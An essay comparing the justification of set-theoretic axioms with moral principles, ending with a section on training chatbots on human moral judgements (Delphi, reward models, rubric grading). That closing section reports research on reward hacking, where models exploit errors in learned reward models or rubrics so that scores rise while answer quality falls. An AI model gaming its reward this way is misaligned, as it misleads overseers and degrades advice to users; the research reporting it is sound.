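The axiom of choice states that for any collection of non-empty, non-overlapping sets, there is a set containing exactly one member of each. Russell illustrated it with shoes and socks. From infinitely many pairs of shoes, you can pick one shoe from each pair by always taking the left one. The two socks in a pair are alike, so no such rule is available, but the axiom guarantees that a selection exists anyway.

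Most people find the axiom of choice natural, and it has plausible consequences, such as that, of any two sets, one is at least as large as the other. But in 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used it to prove that a solid ball can be split into finitely many pieces that can be reassembled, without stretching, into two balls the same size as the original.

A mathematician who finds this incredible can reject choice, replace it with a weaker axiom that does not have this consequence, or accept the result and revise her beliefs about volume. Most mathematicians have taken the last option. The pieces are so scattered that they have no defined volume, so the rule that cutting something up preserves its total volume does not apply. Heron calls choice a paradigm case of extrinsic justification, because mathematicians use it in algebra, topology, analysis and geometry.

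Not everyone who uses the axiom of choice believes it. According to the mathematician Pierre Cartier, Pierre Deligne admitted that he used it for convenience and did not think it was true.

Logicians can also find out exactly what choice adds. According to the Partition Principle, a set divided into non-overlapping parts never has more parts than members. Choice implies this principle, but for over a century nobody knew whether the principle implied choice. A model proved that it does not, in results OpenAI released in October 2026. Karagila (2026), in *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics*, complains that the paper containing the proof is too badly written for a specialist like him to follow. Even a clearly written proof would leave open whether choice is true, because it would show only that someone can accept the principle and reject choice without contradicting herself.

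### Maximising welfare and the surgeon

The moral principle that people should do whatever produces the most welfare overall is attractive in much the same way as the axiom of choice. It is simple, and its implications are plausible in many cases, such as Harman's example of a doctor who can save either one patient or five. But in another of Harman's examples, it also seems to require a surgeon to kill the man in Room 306 for his organs.

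Someone who finds this verdict appalling has the same three options. She can reject the principle, or weaken it to say, for instance, that people should produce as much welfare as they can without killing anyone. Or she can conclude that the surgeon should operate and that her reaction is misleading.

Defenders of the principle explain that reaction by noting that a real surgeon who killed patients would probably get caught, and people would then be afraid to go to hospital. We learned to condemn such killings in a world where they do more harm than good, so our reaction may be unreliable when we imagine a case where they don't. Similarly, we learned about volume from objects that have one, which explains why our expectations fail for pieces that have none.

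The mathematical explanation is much stronger. Even someone who rejects choice can check the proof that, if the ball can be doubled, at least one of the pieces has no volume. The moral explanation depends on a theory about where our reactions come from. Many people still condemn the surgeon after hearing it and being assured that nobody will ever find out what he did. They may be reacting out of habit, or they may have noticed something that the principle leaves out, and we have no comparable proof to settle which.

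Usefulness also supports the principle of maximising welfare less than it supports the axiom of choice. The axiom is useful because it lets mathematicians prove things they could not prove before. The welfare principle yields new verdicts, but so would a rule that told people to obey the eldest person in the room. New verdicts count in the principle's favour only if we have some reason to think they are correct.

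### A prediction about infinite games

Gödel's verifiable consequences could supply that reason in mathematics. Supporters of new axioms think they have found some in the study of infinite games. In these games, two players agree on a set of infinite sequences of whole numbers, then take turns naming whole numbers for ever. The first player wins if the sequence they produce belongs to the set, and otherwise the second player wins. The game is determined if one player has a strategy that always wins.

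Choice implies that some of these games are not determined, but the known examples use sets that nobody can describe explicitly. Projective sets are sets that mathematicians can build from simple sets in finitely many specified steps. Projective determinacy is the claim that every game played with a projective set is determined. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove this claim.

In the 1980s Martin and John Steel derived projective determinacy from large cardinal axioms, according to which there are infinite sets so big that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Hugh Woodin showed that, conversely, if projective determinacy is true, there are models of set theory containing any finite number of the large cardinals that Martin and Steel used.

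Projective determinacy settles most of the natural questions about projective sets that ZFC leaves open. For example, it implies that every bounded projective set in ordinary space has a volume. The pieces into which Banach and Tarski divide a ball therefore cannot all be projective, so this strange consequence of the axiom of choice does not affect the sets that mathematicians usually define.

Large cardinal axioms have also led to a successful prediction. In 1970 Martin used one to prove that a class of games is determined, including all games played with Borel sets. At the time nobody could prove that Borel games are determined from ZFC alone. If someone had found a Borel game that was not determined, that would have refuted the large cardinal axiom. In 1975 Martin proved from ZFC alone that all Borel games are determined. This is the claim about infinite games that cannot be proved without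 the axiom of replacement.

That is good evidence, though it confirms only a small part of what the axiom implies. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) counts Woodin, Steel and Martin among those who find success of this kind compelling. Feferman, however, thought the larger cardinals were useful tools without genuine intrinsic support. Wrigley (2019), in *Axiomatization and Incompleteness in Arithmetic and Set Theory*, argues that even someone who shares Gödel's belief in a real world of sets should not expect methods borrowed from natural science to justify these axioms.

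A rival axiom, the axiom of constructibility (usually written V = L), states roughly that the only sets are those that can be defined step by step from earlier ones. It contradicts projective determinacy and the large cardinal axioms that imply it. Ronald Jensen, who did much of the leading work on V = L, found it attractive and traced disputes over such axioms to "deeply rooted differences in mathematical taste".

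Maddy denies that choosing axioms is a matter of taste, because she thinks it is an objective fact that some mathematical concepts are deep and others are not. The concept of a group, for instance, turned out to connect many parts of mathematics, regardless of what anyone wanted. Heron disagrees with her about comparisons between axioms. He argues that an axiom is supported by theoretical virtues, such as those scientists look for in a theory, and that judgements about which axiom does better depend partly on the person judging.

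The choice between V = L and large cardinal axioms illustrates Heron's point. V = L settles almost every question that ZFC leaves open, which should appeal to someone who wants definite answers. Large cardinal axioms allow for a richer universe of sets. Mathematicians can agree on every theorem about these axioms and still prefer different ones. Moral philosophers face a similar choice when one theory is simpler and another matches more of our judgements about cases.

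### The Continuum Hypothesis

Two infinite sets have the same size if their members can be paired off one to one. There are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because each whole number can be paired with its double. Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers (the numbers that mark the points on a line) than whole numbers. The Continuum Hypothesis states that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers.

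Gödel showed in 1938 that ZFC, if consistent, cannot refute the continuum hypothesis, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that ZFC cannot prove it either. Gödel hoped that large cardinal axioms would settle it, but the usual ones do not. The axiom V = L implies that the hypothesis is true, while some of the proposals called forcing axioms imply that it is false. *What model companionship can say about the Continuum problem* (2022) argues for strong forcing axioms and concludes that its argument is neither purely intrinsic nor purely extrinsic.

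Around 2000, Woodin argued that the hypothesis is false, but he later developed a plan to describe a single best universe of sets, in which it would be true. Quanta Magazine's *Is Mathematics Mostly Chaos or Mostly Order?* (2025) reports that two new notions of infinity, one of them the exacting cardinal, challenge the plan. Osinski's *Compactness beyond choice and HOD* (2026) states that a conjecture of Woodin's that is central to the plan is false if certain combinations of exacting cardinals with other large cardinals are consistent.

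Woodin's change of mind resembles Judith Jarvis Thomson's about the trolley problem. Both had reasons, and neither had made a mistake that others could point out. But other mathematicians may prove or refute the conjectures that Woodin's plan depends on, while nobody knows how to prove or refute the premise that Thomson's critics reject.

### Do people agree on the data?

Russell and Gödel compared axioms with laws of nature. Ash and Clarke-Doane think the comparison fails because scientists mostly agree about what they observe, while people who argue about axioms often disagree about the intuitions that the axioms are supposed to explain. For example, some physicists explain the motion of galaxies by dark matter, and others deny that it exists and change the law of gravity instead, but both groups accept the same measurements.

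Some of the disagreements are surprisingly basic. Hermann Weyl called a standard axiom about the real numbers false. Edward Nelson distrusted mathematical induction, the rule that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. Friedman has met people who dispute that 2¹⁰⁰, a number with 31 digits, exists.

Ash and Clarke-Doane question whether these dissenters are just a few eccentrics with faulty intuitions, like scientists with poor eyesight. They argue that a colour-blind scientist knows she is colour-blind and doesn't think everyone else is hallucinating. Nelson was a fine mathematician and saw no defect in himself. The majority's agreement isn't very reassuring either, because many people accept an axiom simply because their teachers did.

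Physicists also argue about what their theories mean. At one workshop for experts on quantum mechanics, 13 people favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, 8 favoured many worlds, 9 chose other views, and 18 chose none of them or were undecided. But Ash and Clarke-Doane point out that this disagreement was about how to explain the experimental results, which all of the interpretations accept.

They conclude that, when it comes to axioms, mathematics is more like philosophy than physics. They take this as a reason for pluralism, the view that rival theories may each be true of something. If they are right, morality is no worse off than mathematics in this respect, since moral philosophers also argue about the cases they use as data.

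Their argument is convincing for infinite sets but much less so for small calculations. As evidence that people will dispute anything, they cite the philosopher Mark Balaguer, who denies that "4 is even" is true. But like Field, he objects only to the existence of numbers and can still do sums. Someone who doubts that 2¹⁰⁰ exists still agrees that 7 × 13 = 91. So mathematicians do share some data, even if the data don't settle the dispute over the axiom of choice.

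People share some moral data too, but moral disagreement arises over much more ordinary questions. Mathematicians can do a great deal of work before they reach a question that depends on the Continuum Hypothesis, whereas sensible people can disagree about whether to break a promise in order to help a sick neighbour.

### How to refute an axiom

Shared calculations are useful because a bad axiom can conflict with them. A bad axiom can also contradict itself, as Frege's did. In the late 1960s William Reinhardt proposed an axiom that seemed to be the natural limit of a series of ever stronger large cardinal axioms. It states that every set can be sent to a set, with some sent to sets other than themselves, so that whatever is true of any sets is also true of the sets they are sent to. Soon afterwards Kenneth Kunen proved that this contradicts ZFC.

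Kunen's proof uses the axiom of choice, and Schlutzenberg (2024), in *On the consistency of ZF with an elementary embedding*, notes that nobody had found a proof without it. McCallum offered one in *The choiceless cardinals are inconsistent* (2017) but withdrew it, and in January 2026 he presented another in *Inconsistency of Reinhardt cardinals with ZF*. In April 2026, *Free Left Distributive Algebras and a Canonical Extension* still described the question as open. Woodin introduced even stronger axioms over 30 years ago, partly to see whether they would contradict ZF, and Osinski reported in September that no contradiction had arisen.

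Kunen showed that nobody can consistently accept both Reinhardt's axiom and ZFC, however strong their intuitions are. But someone who likes Reinhardt's axiom can keep it by giving up the axiom of choice, much as someone who likes maximising welfare can keep that principle by giving up their judgement about the surgeon.

Reinhardt himself refuted another natural idea. Many set theorists believe that the universe of sets is too vast to describe, so anything true of the whole is already true of some stage of it. The stages are like the steps of an endless staircase. Every run of steps that begins at the bottom and stops somewhere has more steps above it. But if the staircase is cut off at any step, the runs that went past the cut now end at the new top, with no steps above them. So what was true of the runs on the whole staircase is false on every shortened one. Set theorists have had to restrict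 the idea to avoid such examples, and McCallum accepts that anyone who relies on it needs some separate evidence of consistency.

A machine can carry out this kind of test. theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on a report that someone had used an OpenAI model to find a simple theoretical computer, with only 192 states, that stops if and only if New Foundations is inconsistent. New Foundations is a rival to ZFC that W. V. Quine proposed in 1937. If the machine ever stopped, even people who found the theory's axioms self-evident would have to agree that it was refuted. Randall Holmes and Sky Wilshaw have proved that New Foundations is consistent, so the machine will run forever.

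The test misses many false theories. If ZFC is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, adding the false axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" produces no contradiction. The enlarged theory implies that a machine searching for a contradiction in ZFC will eventually stop. The machine will in fact run forever, but nobody can establish this by watching it for a finite time.

The test cannot settle every dispute about axioms, either. Gödel also showed in 1938 that if ZF is consistent, adding choice cannot make it inconsistent. Any statement of ordinary arithmetic that follows from ZFC already follows from ZF, so no calculation can count against choice in particular. The same is true of the Continuum Hypothesis and its denial, because adding either to ZFC proves no new statements of arithmetic.

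| Claim | Main support | Main doubt | Could it introduce a contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Needed for important theorems | May not follow from the iterative conception | Not if Lean's basic rules are consistent |
| Choice | Natural, and useful in many subjects | Implies that a ball can be doubled | Not if ZF is consistent |
| Projective determinacy | Follows from large cardinals and settles many questions | Contradicts V = L | Yes, as far as anyone can prove from ZFC |
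| Continuum Hypothesis | Follows from V = L | Contradicts some forcing axioms | Not if ZFC is consistent |

Logic can refute moral principles too. Singh found that one version of Kant's principle implied a contradiction, so anyone who believed that version would have had to change it. But most moral principles that people argue about are clearly consistent, including the principle of maximising welfare and a principle that forbids killing whatever the consequences. In this respect both resemble the Continuum Hypothesis more than Reinhardt's axiom.

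Large cardinal axioms could also fail a kind of check that we can't apply to the principle of maximising welfare. They imply new claims about arithmetic and games, and mathematicians can sometimes check these claims without assuming the axioms, as Martin did with Borel sets. We can check how many patients the surgeon would save, but to count the killing against the principle we need another moral judgement, which a defender of the principle can reject without making any mistake that a calculation would expose.

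## Disagreement and pluralism

Set theorists disagree about the Continuum Hypothesis, and moral philosophers disagree about the surgeon. The philosopher Brian Leiter thinks the disagreement in the two subjects still differs, "certainly in degree" (*Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement*, National Humanities Center, 2010). In *Moral Skepticism and Moral Disagreement in Nietzsche* (2009), he points out that Kantians and utilitarians have refined their theories for over two hundred years and still disagree about what makes an act right. Lifelong Kantians do not convert to utilitarianism. Mathematicians, like physicists and chemists, reach the same results in very different cultures.

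Leiter argues against moral realism by citing disagreement among philosophers who share many beliefs and have had plenty of time to reach agreement, whereas other critics often cite the customs of distant societies. Following Nietzsche, he suggests that there are no moral facts for these philosophers to find and each accepts the premises that suit his own psychological needs. He thinks this explanation is simpler than supposing that most of them have missed the moral facts. But if philosophers' needs distort their judgement that much, they would probably disagree even if there were facts to find.

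In a 2015 comment on Leiter's blog, Leiter Reports, Branden Fitelson rejected the contrast with mathematics. He wrote that the debate about the Continuum Hypothesis is about as intractable as debates get in any field.

### Who disagrees, and about what?

Clarke-Doane replies to Leiter that "widespread disagreement" can mean either that people disagree about many kinds of claim or that a large share of people disagree with one another.

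Mathematicians disagree about many kinds of claim. Jonas (2019), in *Mathematical and moral disagreement*, describes a dispute over whether a set can contain itself. George Boolos called such sets pathological, while Peter Aczel wanted to keep them because they help to express new ideas. Mathematicians disagree even about logic. Intuitionists do not accept as a general law that either a statement or its denial must hold, so they reject some proofs that other mathematicians consider sound.

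It is harder to show that many mathematicians disagree, because few seem to have a serious view about which axioms are true. Clarke-Doane, who offers this as an impression and cites no survey, thinks we should count only those who have one. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 mathematicians have an opinion about the Continuum Hypothesis, and that 12 think it false and 8 think it true. Two mathematicians picked at random from the 1,000 will hold opposite opinions about once in 5,000 tries, while two picked from the 20 will do so about half the time. The second figure is the fairer measure of disagreement, since nobody would call a claim self-evident merely because most people had never considered it.

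Clarke-Doane adds that people's religion and personal interests affect their moral opinions much more than their opinions about sets. We can therefore blame some moral disagreement on bias, but we can't easily do the same for a dispute between two able mathematicians with nothing at stake.

He is right that Leiter's contrast shrinks when we compare moral principles with axioms instead of theorems. But the people who take a view on the Continuum Hypothesis are unusual, and many of them chose to study it because it was unsettled. The other 980 can ignore it for their whole careers. Moral questions are harder to avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* lists capital punishment, euthanasia, abortion and eating meat among the usual examples, and someone with no opinion about eating meat still has to decide whether to eat it.

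### Every consistent theory

Mathematicians have settled at least one long dispute by accepting both positions. Euclid assumed that, given a line and a point not on it, exactly one line through the point never meets the first. In hyperbolic geometry there are many such lines. Each geometry is true of its own kind of space, so mathematicians no longer ask which one is true. Physicists investigate which one fits physical space.

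Pluralists about mathematics treat sets in the same way. Mark Balaguer defends full-blooded Platonism, the view that all logically possible mathematical objects exist. On this view, if it is consistent to accept the Continuum Hypothesis and also consistent to reject it, then it is true in some universes of sets and false in others. The set theorist Joel David Hamkins calls the collection of these universes the multiverse. He regards the Continuum Hypothesis as settled, because set theorists understand in detail how it holds in some universes and fails in others. Balaguer is more cautious and allows that set theorists might one day agree on a single standard universe.

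The pluralist claims that different consistent theories are each true of different set-like things. Eklund (2020), in *The Normative Pluriverse*, calls it careless to say simply that every consistent theory is true, since two consistent theories can contradict each other. One might object that the two sides are then merely talking about different things. Jonas answers that both start from the same rough idea of a set and make it precise in different ways.

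Pluralism also offers an answer to the access challenge. Field could explain why mathematicians' axioms are consistent, but not why they are true. If pluralists are right, the mathematical universe is so large that every consistent theory is true of some part of it. A mathematician who avoids contradiction will therefore describe real mathematical objects, even though they have no effect on her.

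Jonas also uses pluralism against David Enoch's defence of moral realism. Enoch observes that when two people disagree about arithmetic, we assume one of them has made a mistake and do not give up realism about numbers. He thinks moral realists may treat moral disagreement the same way. Jonas replies that realists about mathematics need not assume a mistake, because both parties may be right about different parts of mathematical reality. She says this reply requires only that pluralism be a coherent option.

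Pluralism can explain why mathematicians are reliable only if it is true. Hugh Woodin, who is looking for one best universe of sets, does not accept it, and pluralists can't settle their dispute with him by declaring both sides right. Enoch's example was about arithmetic, where almost everyone assumes that a disagreement involves a mistake.

### Only one arithmetic

The usual axioms of arithmetic, like those of ZFC, stay consistent if we add the false claim that they are inconsistent. So a pluralist should expect the enlarged theory to describe something. It describes a structure in which extra "numbers" come after all the ordinary ones, and one of the extras codes a supposed proof of a contradiction.

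Clarke-Doane points out that in this structure, a computer searching for a contradiction does stop, but the number of minutes it takes is one of the structure's extra numbers. Most people would insist that the computer never stops.

Balaguer can agree with them. For him, a claim is true without qualification only if it is true in the structure people have in mind, not just in some structure. When people do arithmetic, they have the ordinary numbers in mind, so 2 + 2 = 4 is true without qualification. But their idea of a set may be too vague to pick out a single universe of sets. If so, neither the Continuum Hypothesis nor its denial is true without qualification.

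Berry, in *(Probably) Not Companions in Guilt*, relies on a strong form of mathematical induction to explain how people single out the ordinary numbers. This form applies to any collection of numbers. Applied to the collection of ordinary numbers, it implies that there are no other numbers. This works only if "any collection" has a definite meaning, but pluralists about sets consider collections indefinite. Jonas acknowledges that one may ask why we can't single out the sets by the same means as the numbers.

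Clarke-Doane makes an exception for arithmetic too. He partly endorses the view, associated with the mathematician Leopold Kronecker, that God created a single set of whole numbers, though he thinks other structures vary endlessly. He argues that we need some arithmetic with definite answers even to state the access challenge. Pluralists also need it because Gödel's coding turns the claim that a theory is consistent into a claim about whole numbers. If the truth of that claim varied from one structure to another, the list of theories that pluralists think are true of something would vary too.

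So pluralism does not remove the access challenge entirely. Somebody still has to explain how people know which theories are consistent.

### Toppings and royal families

Jonas, following Balaguer, replies that everybody faces this question, pluralist or not. That is true, but it doesn't answer the question. Berry tries to explain how people could have learned from ordinary objects what is logically possible.

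Whatever is actual must be possible. Suppose you doubt that three relationships could hold among some people in a certain complicated pattern. I can change your mind by showing that friendship, being someone's nephew and having served together in the army form that pattern in the Swedish royal family.

People could learn what is impossible from things that never happen. Suppose customers at an ice-cream bar can take or refuse each of three toppings. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, so nine customers can never all choose differently. Someone who thought nine combinations were possible would need a special law to explain why ice-cream customers never manage it. She would need another law for people tossing three coins, and more for planets and poems. It is far simpler to conclude that nothing with only three yes-or-no features can differ in nine ways. Berry thinks people could then combine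 such lessons into general principles, and correct those principles when they conflicted.

Nobody has observed the very large infinite sets that set theorists study, so a critic might compare Berry's account to learning about the birds of Canada by watching birds in New Mexico. Berry accepts the comparison. Someone who had seen only New Mexico's birds would expect Canadian birds to breathe oxygen and have hollow bones, but would be unsure about much else. Similarly, mathematicians are confident about whole numbers but have fewer and less confident beliefs about very large sets.

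Berry deliberately simplifies her account, and she admits that applying it to strong principles such as her form of induction takes more work. But it explains a lot with very little. It also helps that people can discover mistakes about consistency, as Frege did when Russell derived a contradiction from his axiom.

### Moral twin earth

Berry argues that moral realists cannot borrow this solution. She imagines mathematicians who study numbers without 17. Whenever addition would give 17 they write 13, so for them 8 + 9 = 13, and whenever multiplication would give 17 they write 22. This arithmetic is pointless but not false. If we met people who used it, we would conclude that they meant something different by "plus" and that their sums were correct in that sense.

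We react differently to people with an unfamiliar morality. In 1992 Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons described a planet called Moral Twin Earth. Suppose that on Earth, people's use of "good" follows the consequences of actions. People on Moral Twin Earth use the word much as we do, but their use follows a theory based on duties. Suppose one person from each planet considers the surgeon and the man in Room 306. The person from Earth says that operating would be good because it saves more lives, and the twin denies it. They seem to disagree, even though each uses the word as people at home do.

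Horgan and Timmons were attacking naturalists who thought a moral word refers to whatever property guides people's use of it. On that view, the two visitors are talking about different properties and do not disagree. Berry uses the case more broadly. Moral realists think at most one of the visitors can be right, however coherent both moralities are. They therefore have to explain how people arrived at the right morality out of all the coherent ones, whereas mathematicians only had to arrive at something coherent.

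One way to avoid this is to say that "wrong" works like "edible", which applies to whatever the speaker can digest. Both visitors could then be right, but what they said would depend on their own feelings, and moral realists want more than that. Followers of Kant hope instead that only one morality is fully coherent. Berry considers this far more controversial than the corresponding view of mathematics. The attempts to formalise Kant's principle support her, since someone still had to decide that being called John Doe is morally irrelevant.

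Jonas asks what a "moral universe" could be. In her example, Peter thinks people who murder for pleasure should be executed, and Mary thinks they should be imprisoned for life. If a moral universe is the set of norms that some culture accepts, then Peter and Mary may both be right, but only because moral truth would then depend on people's attitudes, which realists deny. Jonas says that if a moral universe is instead a complete and consistent set of moral facts, realists must regard only one such set as correct.

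She comes close to assuming her conclusion in her second answer, because a pluralist about morality would say that several of these sets are equally real. Her better argument is that people use moral language to decide how to act together in the one world they share. The Continuum Hypothesis can be true in one universe of sets and false in another, but Peter and Mary are arguing about the same prisoner, and the state cannot both execute him and let him live.

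### Ought and ought*

Eklund notes that a kind of moral pluralism is almost trivially true. Some acts produce the most happiness and some conform to certain rules, and everyone can agree that acts have these properties, even if at most one of the properties is rightness. Perhaps a realist could accept all the rival moral properties and say that each morality is true of its own property. Clarke-Doane argues that this would leave our original question unanswered.

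If two set theorists learn that the axiom of choice is true of some sets and false of others, they can stop arguing about whether it is true. Now suppose the followers of a rival morality use the term "ought*" to praise, blame and make decisions, just as we use "ought". The woman who promised to help her friend learns that she ought to stay with her sick neighbour but ought* to go to her friend. Even though she knows all the facts about both properties, she still has to decide whether to stay or go.

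Clarke-Doane calls this the New Open Question Argument. Moore argued that someone can know everything else about an act and still wonder whether it is good. Clarke-Doane thinks someone can also know that an act is good and still wonder whether to do it.

Clarke-Doane concludes that a subject can have realism without objectivity, or objectivity without realism, though philosophers often treat the two as the same thing. Facts about sets may be independent of us even though a question about the axiom of choice has no single answer. Practical questions do require a single answer, because a person can only do one thing, but he thinks no fact determines that answer.

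Eklund objects that a rival property need not trouble anyone. We can stipulate that a person ought+ to do something if she ought to do it and it isn't helping someone cross the street on a Thursday. Ought+ is a legitimate property, but it gives nobody a reason to hesitate before helping someone cross on a Thursday. So the existence of ought* is not enough to unsettle the woman, who may simply care about what she ought to do. Eklund thinks there is a serious problem here, but to state it properly we need to say what ought and its troublesome rivals share that ought+ lacks.

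Realists might say that the real "ought" stands out because it marks a more natural division in the world. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, answers with an example of Eklund's. Suppose two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's favourites all happen to contain a certain chemical element. Their word picks out a more natural property, but this does not give them better taste. If calling a property "natural" is itself supposed to imply that we should be guided by it, then the rival morality will have its own version, natural*, and the woman's question will remain open. Clarke-Doane adds that even if no rival properties exist, she could still ask whether to be guided by the only one there is.

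Sarah McGrath replied that some facts settle questions of this kind, since knowing what will happen settles what to expect. Clarke-Doane denies even this, arguing that what will happen does not imply what we ought to expect, and that forming an expectation, like making a decision, is something a person does. This seems a serious weakness in his view, because it is hard to understand someone who is certain that it will rain but still wonders whether to expect rain.

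Berry, in *Morality and Mathematics Book Review*, makes a similar point about "ought". She suggests that people who understand the word and accept that they ought to stay will intend to stay, unless they are torn or weak-willed. Hearing about ought* might make the woman reconsider, but she would then be reconsidering what she really ought to do.

In 2026 Clarke-Doane answered a closely related objection, that knowing what we ought to do is all there is to settling what to do. If "settling" is a factual relation, he says, then there is also an alternative relation, settling*, and the problem arises again. If it is a commitment and not a fact, he agrees that it ends the matter, but says this was his point all along. He and Berry are closer here than they seem, because on both views the woman cannot consult a list of facts in place of deciding. Clarke-Doane thinks she can know what she ought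 to do and still have to make up her mind, while Berry thinks she cannot fully accept that she ought to stay until she has made up her mind.

Berry also asks why making a choice should commit anyone to objectivity. Clarke-Doane says that in practical matters "we have to take a stand", but a diner also has to order something, and need not suppose that one dish on the menu is correct. This objection seems right. The woman can do only one thing, but it doesn't follow that there is one correct thing for her to do. She still cannot act on both moralities when they conflict, and a learner will have the same difficulty.

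### Two set theories and two moralities

Suppose one pupil learns set theory from a teacher who accepts V = L, and another learns it from a teacher who accepts large cardinals. Asked whether projective determinacy is true, the first will say no and the second yes. If pluralists are right, neither has made a mistake. Even a teacher who rejects pluralism can mark their proofs, since both pupils can begin their answers with "if these axioms hold". If a pupil turns out to have learned a different theory from the one his teacher intended, stating the axioms can clear up the misunderstanding, and the pupil's proofs are still worth having.

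Suppose one pupil learns morality from people who put promises first, and another from people who put the sick first. Both are consistent. A woman asks them whether to go and meet a friend, as she promised, or stay with her ill neighbour. The first pupil tells her to go and the second tells her to stay. Telling her that each is right about something doesn't help, because she can't do both.

A pupil could know the wrong morality perfectly. Clarke-Doane remarks that knowing a rival morality would be as bad in practice as having false moral beliefs. If pluralists are right, a pupil who learns set theory and never contradicts himself is bound to be right about some sets. But a pupil who learns morality could be just as consistent, and say only true things about the property he had learned to recognise, and still tell the surgeon to kill the man in Room 306.

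## What machines learn from human moral judgements

Chatbots learn morality much as those two pupils did, from the verdicts of the people who teach them. The simplest method is to show a model many situations, each labelled with a person's verdict.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations and trained a system called Delphi to predict them (*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*). Delphi labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. On situations outside its training data, it matched the crowdworkers' labels 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. When trained on only 0.1% of the examples, it still reached 86.9%, so the language model it was built on had probably already learned a good deal about people's moral opinions.

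Not all the labels concern morality. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to an early version of the work, points out that Delphi also classes drinking soy milk as bad if you are allergic to soy. Jiang and colleagues included such judgements on purpose, citing psychologists who see no clear line between moral and social norms. They describe Delphi as a model of what certain people think, mostly educated white Americans, and do not endorse their opinions. Delphi's answers reflect this group's views. For example, it classes eating with your left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

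The team also tested Delphi on about 8,000 statements that combined rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with different groups of people, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them overall, but about 6% of those concerning groups such as rich, poor and homeless people. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, it rejected only 0.2%, so it may have rejected some of the original statements as inaccurate descriptions of how the world treats the poor. Jiang and colleagues could count the rejections as mistakes because they had assumed that everybody has these rights.

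### Turning preferences into scores

A one-word verdict is not much use for training a chatbot that writes several paragraphs of advice. Trainers usually rely on a reward model instead, which gives every reply a score, s. They fit the scores so that this formula predicts people's choices between two replies as well as possible:

Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If two replies have the same score, the formula predicts that people will prefer each one half the time. It predicts that they will prefer a reply with a 1-point lead 73% of the time and one with a 3-point lead 95% of the time.

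Suppose 1,000 people read two replies to the woman who promised to help her friend move, and 600 prefer the one that tells her to stay with her sick neighbour. The score gap that best fits these choices is about 0.4 points in that reply's favour. The gap would be the same whether the 600 had thought harder about promises than the other 400 or simply liked the reply's tone.

The lead reflects how many people preferred a reply, but a chatbot trained only to get the highest score will tell the woman to stay every time. This may help to explain a pattern in models' moral answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of models' answers with a worldwide survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models shared the public's overall preferences but applied them almost without exception, while people's preferences were more graded. Reward models may not be the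 cause, since a chatbot that always gave its most probable answer would show the same pattern.

Scores also become less reliable as a chatbot gets better at earning them. In 2023 Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained models against a learned reward model and scored the results with a second, "gold" reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) summarises their finding that the gold score rises, peaks and then falls as training goes on. It falls because the chatbot has started to exploit the first reward model's mistakes. Gao and his colleagues could see this because they had decided to treat the gold model's scores as the truth.

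### Writing the criteria down

Trainers can list what a good reply should contain and have another model, the judge, mark each item, instead of asking which reply is better overall. A rubric for the woman's question might give 3 points for noticing that her friend is relying on her and 2 for asking whether someone else could sit with the neighbour, and take off 3 for suggesting that she lie. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes rubrics as a middle ground between automatic checks and a single overall grade.

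*MoReBench* (2025) is the largest attempt covered here to mark moral reasoning against criteria written by experts. Its 53 experts, most of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. When two experts marked the same replies, they agreed well, at 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge model's marks scored about 76 out of 100 against an expert's, on a measure that penalises both missed criteria and criteria wrongly ticked.

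The team then asked experts to write good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. One set scored 0.53 on average and the other 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team wanted this result because they think the dilemmas have more than one defensible answer, and the rubric is meant to reward careful reasoning whatever its conclusion. Although this is a sensible way to grade a philosophy essay, the scores would not help the woman choose between going and staying, since she could get a high-scoring argument for either.

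The 14 models tested, all from 2025, met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. Their scores had almost no correlation with their results in mathematics. These results are tentative because the sample is small and the smaller models in a family sometimes beat the larger ones, perhaps because they wrote out more reasoning that the judge could credit.

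Chatbots can exploit rubrics, just as they can exploit reward models. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes models trained to give medical advice with a reward that added up the criteria each answer met. Coverage of the listed criteria rose by 5 percentage points, while appropriateness fell by 28, to less than half its starting level. Judge models from two other families, shown the answers without the rubric, preferred the untrained model, one in about two thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all. *Rubric Dropout* tests rubric-trained models on unfamiliar tasks and finds the same rise and fall that Gao and his colleagues saw. As a remedy, it leaves out some criteria at random at each training step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training.

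In the medical case, a separate set of criteria from physicians exposed the problem. Philosophers could also write a second rubric for moral advice, but if the two rubrics disagreed about the woman's promise, someone would have to decide which one was wrong.

### Two ways to earn 2.5 points

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, trained one model on mathematics, moral questions and safety together. The model could earn up to 2.5 points for the content of an answer in each subject, but it earned the points in different ways.

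| Reward | Mathematical answer | Open-ended moral answer |
|---|---|---|
| +2.5 | Equal to the known answer, according to a symbolic check | The judge's log-odds of "yes" over "no" are 1.0 or more |
| −0.5 | Not used | The log-odds are between −0.5 and 1.0 |
| −1.0 | Wrong or unreadable | The log-odds are −0.5 or less |

The symbolic check accepts equivalent answers, such as 0.5 when the answer key gives ½. Like any check on final answers, it can miss bad reasoning, but it accepts a wrong number only if the key is wrong or the software has a bug.

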